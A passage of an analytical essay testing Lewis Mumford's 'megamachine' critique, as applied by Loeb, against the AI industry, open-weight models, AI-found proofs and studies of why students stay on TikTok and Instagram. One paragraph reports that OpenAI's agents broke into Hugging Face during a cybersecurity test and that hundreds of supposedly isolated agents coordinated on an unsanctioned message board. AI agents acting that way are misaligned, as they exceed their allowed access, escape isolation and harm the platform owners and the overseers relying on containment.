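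Rivalry between companies is harder to fit into the argument, because a pyramid had one king, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete to have the best model. Loeb's answer in 2018 was that people who choose between rival systems are still choosing inside the megamachine. He responded similarly to the writer Douglas Rushkoff, who told readers to "program or be programmed", by objecting that the slogan leaves out anyone who would like a life outside programs.

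This answer is harder to defend for open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone with a powerful enough computer to download and run. The best ones are Chinese and some months behind the strongest public models. A translator who runs one offline directs it herself, and no company records what she does with it, which is close to what Mumford meant by democratic technics. Training the model took a large organization and a lot of computing power, so its origins are authoritarian even if her use of it isn't. Loeb would probably reply that she has only sunk deeper into a "computer dominated society", but if that reply is good enough, no use of a computer could count as evidence against the label.

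Parts of the government are also fighting the companies. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The suit concerns a break-in that July, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) got into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. By contrast, the scribes and overseers in Mumford's megamachine passed orders down a chain of command and did not challenge the people at the top in court.

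The break-in is a bigger problem for Mumford's theory than the lawsuit is. He expected automatic parts to obey more reliably than people, but the evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026).

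The AI industry therefore has the concentrated money and political access that Mumford described, but no single authority commands it, and its machines do not reliably follow instructions. Loeb's word for Google and Facebook, "megatechnics", fits each of the big AI companies well enough, but "megamachine" fits the industry as a whole only loosely.

### Mumford's claim that computers cannot invent

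Mumford was wrong about what computers could do. As Loeb summarizes him, he considered the computer a "closed" system and the human mind an "open" one. He thought a computer could follow its program but not invent a new one, and that the brain would always be superior in quality, even where computers caught up in quantity.

AI refuted the claim about invention in 2026. The clearest case involves 3-SAT, a logic problem that asks whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of short conditions. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which many other results relied, every method for solving it needs exponential time. An internal Claude model found the core of a faster method on October 16 with no human input, as Anthropic reported that month in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. An algorithm is a procedure for a computer to follow, so this is almost exactly what Mumford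 thought could not happen. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Claude's reliance on human mathematics does not weaken the case, because Alpöge had learned from it too.

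Most of the argument about power does not depend on the claim. The temple officials who counted grain controlled people with simple arithmetic, and a company that records what everyone buys doesn't need an inventive computer to do the same. If anything, the bribe becomes more tempting when the machine can do more.

Mumford's case for leaving the final decision to people is more mixed. He argued partly from the limits of computers and partly from autonomy, since people who stop deciding no longer direct their own lives. The proofs undercut only the first argument, but they make the second harder to act on, because it is often sensible to defer to a machine that is usually right. Alpöge guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).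 The first version of the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. People certified it as correct, but could do so only because computers had checked it.

Weizenbaum's version of the argument holds up better here. He asked whether computers should do certain things, regardless of whether they could, so his criticism doesn't weaken each time computers improve. He also doubted that a computer could ever have wisdom. The proofs don't settle that question, because most decisions that call for wisdom can't be checked as valid or invalid the way a proof can.

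The refutation most weakens the hope that Mumford and Weizenbaum shared. Mumford believed that a megamachine would fail if enough of its human parts stopped obeying, and Weizenbaum wanted computer scientists to learn to say no. Such refusal works only if the system can't do the work without the people who refuse. A computer scientist who walks out does less harm to a company whose models can find new algorithms by themselves. The company still needs people to build and pay for data centers and to buy what they produce, so refusal could still matter, but it would have to spread well beyond the scientists Weizenbaum was addressing.

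## Disagreements about reform, consent and fatalism

Several writers whom Loeb criticizes would keep the computers that companies own but put them under different control, rather than refuse to work on them.

### Keeping the computers under different control

Douglas Rushkoff argued in *Program or Be Programmed* (2010) that people who can't program leave the important choices to those who can, and so should learn to. The media scholar Christian Fuchs blames the ownership of online platforms. He argues that companies such as Facebook profit from what their users do online, and that a non-profit internet could serve those users instead. In *Inventing the Future* (2015), Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams call for changing the whole economy through full automation and a basic income, so that people would no longer have to work.

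Loeb calls hopes like these "democratic fantasies" because they obscure that the computer, "at least for Mumford", was an authoritarian technology. In his view, it makes no difference to the megamachine whether a president or an activist is using Twitter on a smartphone. He also quotes Mumford's 1954 warning against expecting "a mechanical cure for this mechanical disease". This is an objection to Rushkoff, who offers programming skill as a remedy for the power of programs, but not to Fuchs, because a change of ownership isn't a mechanical cure.

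Mumford himself was less absolute about computers. He wrote in 1970 that their "human employers" had to keep the final decision and "scrutinize the programming". People have to be able to read a program to scrutinize it, so Rushkoff is asking for part of what Mumford asked for. Being able to read the code doesn't give someone the final decision, since an engineer at Facebook can read it and still have no say in what the company does with it.

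"Human employers" is vague. A company whose executives sometimes overrule their software would qualify, and Mumford must have wanted more than that. By his own definition of democracy, the final decision would belong to the whole community, so Fuchs's question of who owns the computer matters a great deal.

Srnicek and Williams are further from Mumford. He wanted people to use the leisure that machines gave them, preferably for skilled work that mass production can't do. But he also thought that saving labor was a pretext, and that the ultimate end of authoritarian technics was "to displace life". He would probably have seen a basic income paid out of fully automated production as another bribe.

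In the same essay Mumford wrote that "large areas of technology" could be "redeemed by the democratic process". One of his examples was childbirth, where he saw hospital routine giving way to methods that returned the initiative to the mother, without calling for an end to hospital births. He also thought the do-it-yourself movement had the right slogan, although it had become caught up in selling people more machines. Loeb could fairly say that home computing did too. But Loeb's answer to the reformers overstates Mumford's position. Mumford set conditions for the good use of computers, and he would have had no reason to if he thought no computer could meet them. *The soft megamachine*, a thesis from Arizona State University, takes the reformist reading much further and turns Mumford's metaphor into a model for "responsible innovation".

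Existing alternatives to Facebook could help settle this. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, mention Mastodon, a nonprofit network whose users can adjust the algorithms that recommend posts. A researcher could find out whether Mastodon's users use that control and how much they would lose by leaving. If nonprofit networks grew large and then monitored their users as closely as Facebook does and made leaving as hard, Loeb would have good evidence that ownership is not the main problem. If they grew that large without doing so, the evidence would favor Fuchs's view.

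### What students would pay to leave together

Defenders of the technology companies have a simpler explanation, that billions of people use the services because they are worth having. Economists can test this by offering people money to quit. If a student turns down $40 to give up TikTok for a month, a month of TikTok is presumably worth more than $40 to her.

Bursztyn and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. To give students a reason to answer honestly, the researchers told them that they would later draw a dollar amount at random and offer it only to those whose answers suggested they would accept it. They then repeated the question, telling students to assume that the researchers would also ask the other participants at their university to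 deactivate. Finally, they asked students how much it would be worth to them to have all the participants, themselves included, deactivate together.

| Average answer from current users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | wants $55 | wants $47 |
| Leaving when other students may leave too | wants $39 | wants $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

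About 90 percent of users put a positive value on having access while their fellow students stayed on the platform, as the companies' defenders would expect. But 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users put a negative value on having the platform on campus.

Both answers can be sincere. If a campus without TikTok counts as zero, and the average user would pay $24 to get there, then using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24 to her. She would also want to be paid $55 to leave alone, so being the only student without it is worth $55 less, or −$79. For Instagram, the same calculation gives −$53. These figures are rough because they are based on averages, but they put a dollar value on what Loeb calls blackmail. The user stays because −$24 is better than −$79, and someone who looked only at the $55 would conclude that she was getting a good deal.

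The switch from wanting money to offering it happens only if other people's use makes life worse for those who stay out. An ordinary network effect doesn't do that. When more people join a payment app, it becomes more useful to those who have it, but a person who pays in cash is no worse off than before. A user would therefore want as much money to see the app vanish as to give it up alone. A network effect of this kind could explain the fall from $55 to $39 in the TikTok answers, but not the switch to offering money.

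People who did not use the platforms gave more direct evidence of this. Of these students, 83 percent would pay to have TikTok turned off on campus, and 56 percent would pay to have Instagram turned off. Loeb wrote about people who had accepted the bribe and were then afraid to leave, but these students had never accepted it. Some people like them eventually join anyway. Researchers cited in UNSW (2026) call them "resistors" and compare the platforms to "parties that people do not wish to attend" but feel they must because others are going. Loeb's account, in which the bribe comes first, therefore describes the history of a platform better than it describes every person on it.

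The experiment also makes the word "blackmail" slightly less strained. Friends cause most of the pressure without meaning to, but companies can add to it. TikTok hides comments from people without an account, and X blocks them from seeing full threads. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can raise demand for its product without improving it, by making things worse for people who don't use it.

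There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The students were young adults on campuses, where people know what their peers are doing, and the offer lasted only four weeks. Asked directly, only 33 percent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, far fewer than the 60 percent who would pay to be rid of it for a month. Perhaps many of them wanted a break from it rather than its abolition. But 57 percent of Instagram users preferred a world without Instagram. Some of the researchers also founded a company, Nomo, that organizes group breaks from social media, so they have a commercial interest in the finding.

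The pressure doesn't apply to every app. Only 5 percent of the students would prefer a world without Maps, which the researchers included as an app with no social side. Loeb lists Google and Amazon next to Facebook, but a person who stops ordering from Amazon doesn't miss news from her friends. The defenders may be right that people keep using services like Amazon because they find them useful. To show otherwise, Loeb would need different evidence.

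### Habit, and where people go next

Addiction could also keep people on a platform they dislike. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that many people spend more time on social media than they would prefer. They estimate that addiction drives about one-third of social media use, according to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap* (2026). Addiction and blackmail have different remedies. Someone with a habit she can't control would benefit from a time limit on her own phone, whatever her friends did. Someone who fears missing out needs her friends to stop as well. Among students who kept using a platform they wished did not exist, 76 percent of Instagram users but only 40 percent of TikTok users gave fear of missing out as their main reason. Loeb's explanation therefore fits Instagram much better than TikTok.

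Another experiment supports his claim that people who leave one platform usually stay within the system. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) followed more than 800 University of Chicago undergraduates who agreed to limit TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day for two weeks. For every ten minutes they cut, they spent 8.6 more minutes on other social apps. In earlier studies, people who quit alone shifted between 9 and 41 percent of the time they saved to other apps. The Chicago study had no randomized control group, so the comparison is uncertain. But it suggests that leaving together, which would seem to be the cure for blackmail, may partly shift the group's activity to other apps.

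The same questions are worth asking about AI. A student might want a lot of money to give up a chatbot for a term, because her classmates would still have theirs and a teacher would compare their essays with hers. If she would also pay for the whole class to give it up, her use of it would be poor evidence that she was glad it existed. The blackmail argument would not apply to her if she would want to keep the chatbot even when her classmates gave up theirs.

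### "A prophet of doom"

Melvin Kranzberg had liked Mumford's early work, but in his 1967 review of the first volume of *The Myth of the Machine* he called Mumford "a prophet of doom" and asked whether something had gone wrong with technology, "Or just the prophet?" At the 1976 conference where Weizenbaum heard him speak, Kranzberg counted Mumford among the "enemies of technology". He also called Mumford a technological determinist, someone who thinks that machines determine the course of society.

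Weizenbaum answered that talk of enemies lets optimists avoid the critics' arguments. He also thought the charge of determinism ignored Mumford's lifelong search for other kinds of technology. He was right about determinism. Mumford wrote that "dreams, wishes, impulses, religious motives" had shaped technics at every stage, which is nearly the opposite of determinism. Swer, who quotes the line, concedes that Mumford described modern technics as though it were heading for a goal of its own, so Kranzberg's charge is understandable.

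A historian reviewing the second volume for The New York Review of Books in November 1970 made a better objection. Mumford had written that people could be sure "of only one fact", that technology's net gain was much smaller than they usually reckoned once they counted waste, pollution and war. The reviewer replied that most of the world's population believed the opposite, "on what seem to them to be good grounds", and that few Indians or Indonesians were worried about having too much. The reviewer added that the preindustrial world had never shown any sign of abolishing famine or early death on a large scale, and that a chain of famines from India to Spain in the late 1860s had death tolls comparable to those of modern wars.

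Mumford never denied that the goods were real, and for a family that would otherwise go without food or medical care, the bribe may be worth accepting even with the loss of autonomy he described. Researchers could use records of hunger, illness and deaths in war to estimate how large the net gain has been. But those records don't measure how much autonomy a longer life is worth, and Mumford had no special right to decide that for people in Indonesia.

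The reviewer also complained that Mumford offered no alternative, only "the preacher's well-known last resort, the change of mind". The book might slow the system down a little, or comfortable readers might admire it and carry on as before. The Book-of-the-Month Club had already selected it. Loeb says that the system permits the criticism it can absorb, but it seems to have absorbed Mumford's easily, which is awkward for Loeb.

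Mumford accepted the role of prophet and compared himself to Jonah, "that terrible fellow" who keeps telling people what they don't want to hear. In the Bible, Jonah warns the city of Nineveh that God will destroy it. His prophecy doesn't come true because the people heed it and mend their ways, and God spares them. Mumford said he would die happy if his tombstone could call him "an absolute fool" whose predictions had never come true, but Loeb points out that those words are not on it.

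The comparison is a good answer to the charge of fatalism, since there is no point in warning people who can't change course. But it also makes Mumford hard to prove wrong, because a disaster would confirm his warning and the absence of one could mean that people listened. Loeb's work on Y2K shows how to test such a claim, because a historian can trace how the warning led to repairs and how the repairs prevented failures. Anyone who credits Mumford with averting a disaster should have to provide similar evidence.

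### What could count against the megamachine

Mumford's fear that "no other choices will remain" seems to contradict his promise that people could walk out of the technocratic prison whenever they chose. The two are consistent if the first is a warning to people who haven't yet accepted the bribe. Loeb can't reconcile them this way, because he wrote in 2018 that "we already live" in the computer-dominated society Mumford feared.

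The TikTok experiment suggests another way to reconcile the two views. A student on her own has no good alternative to staying, but students acting together do. The experiment also shows that Mumford left out the need to coordinate. Many of these students no longer believed that the platform was good for them but were still on it. Changing their minds hadn't given them a way to leave together.

This is a problem for Mumford's theory as well as his politics, because he held that the system depends on belief. Loeb preserves the theory by adding another belief, that resistance is "unforgivably detrimental". He may be right that people believe this, but if a critic can add a new belief whenever people lose an old one, no loss of belief can count against the theory.

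Resistance raises the same difficulty. In Loeb's account, people who switch networks, press for reform or organize on Twitter all serve the megamachine, and those who refuse altogether end up on the margins, which is taken as evidence of its power. The philosopher Karl Popper similarly objected that followers of psychoanalysis could fit any behavior to their theory. Swer thinks Mumford's work was fundamentally Freudian, so Mumford may have taken this fault from Freud.

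The concept's breadth makes this worse. Mumford applied it to Hitler's Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and the United States as well as to ancient Egypt. He remarked that the mummified Stalin made the parallel with Egypt "almost too neat". A concept that fits both labor camps and washing machines gives little idea which of them a government will use to keep people obedient. Breadth alone is not a flaw, since "state" also covers all four countries.

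Some smaller claims taken from the theory have failed. The claim that people stay on a service only for fear of missing out fit Instagram well but Maps badly. Australia has banned children under 16 from having social media accounts, and 34 American states had restricted or prohibited phones in schools by early 2026. These measures challenge the claim that nobody can resist these technologies. Van Dijck had written that the norm was stronger than the law, but governments are now using the law to change the norm. If the bans hold and children find other ways to keep up with their friends, Loeb should accept that people still had a choice. If the children move to another app, he can fairly say that he expected it.
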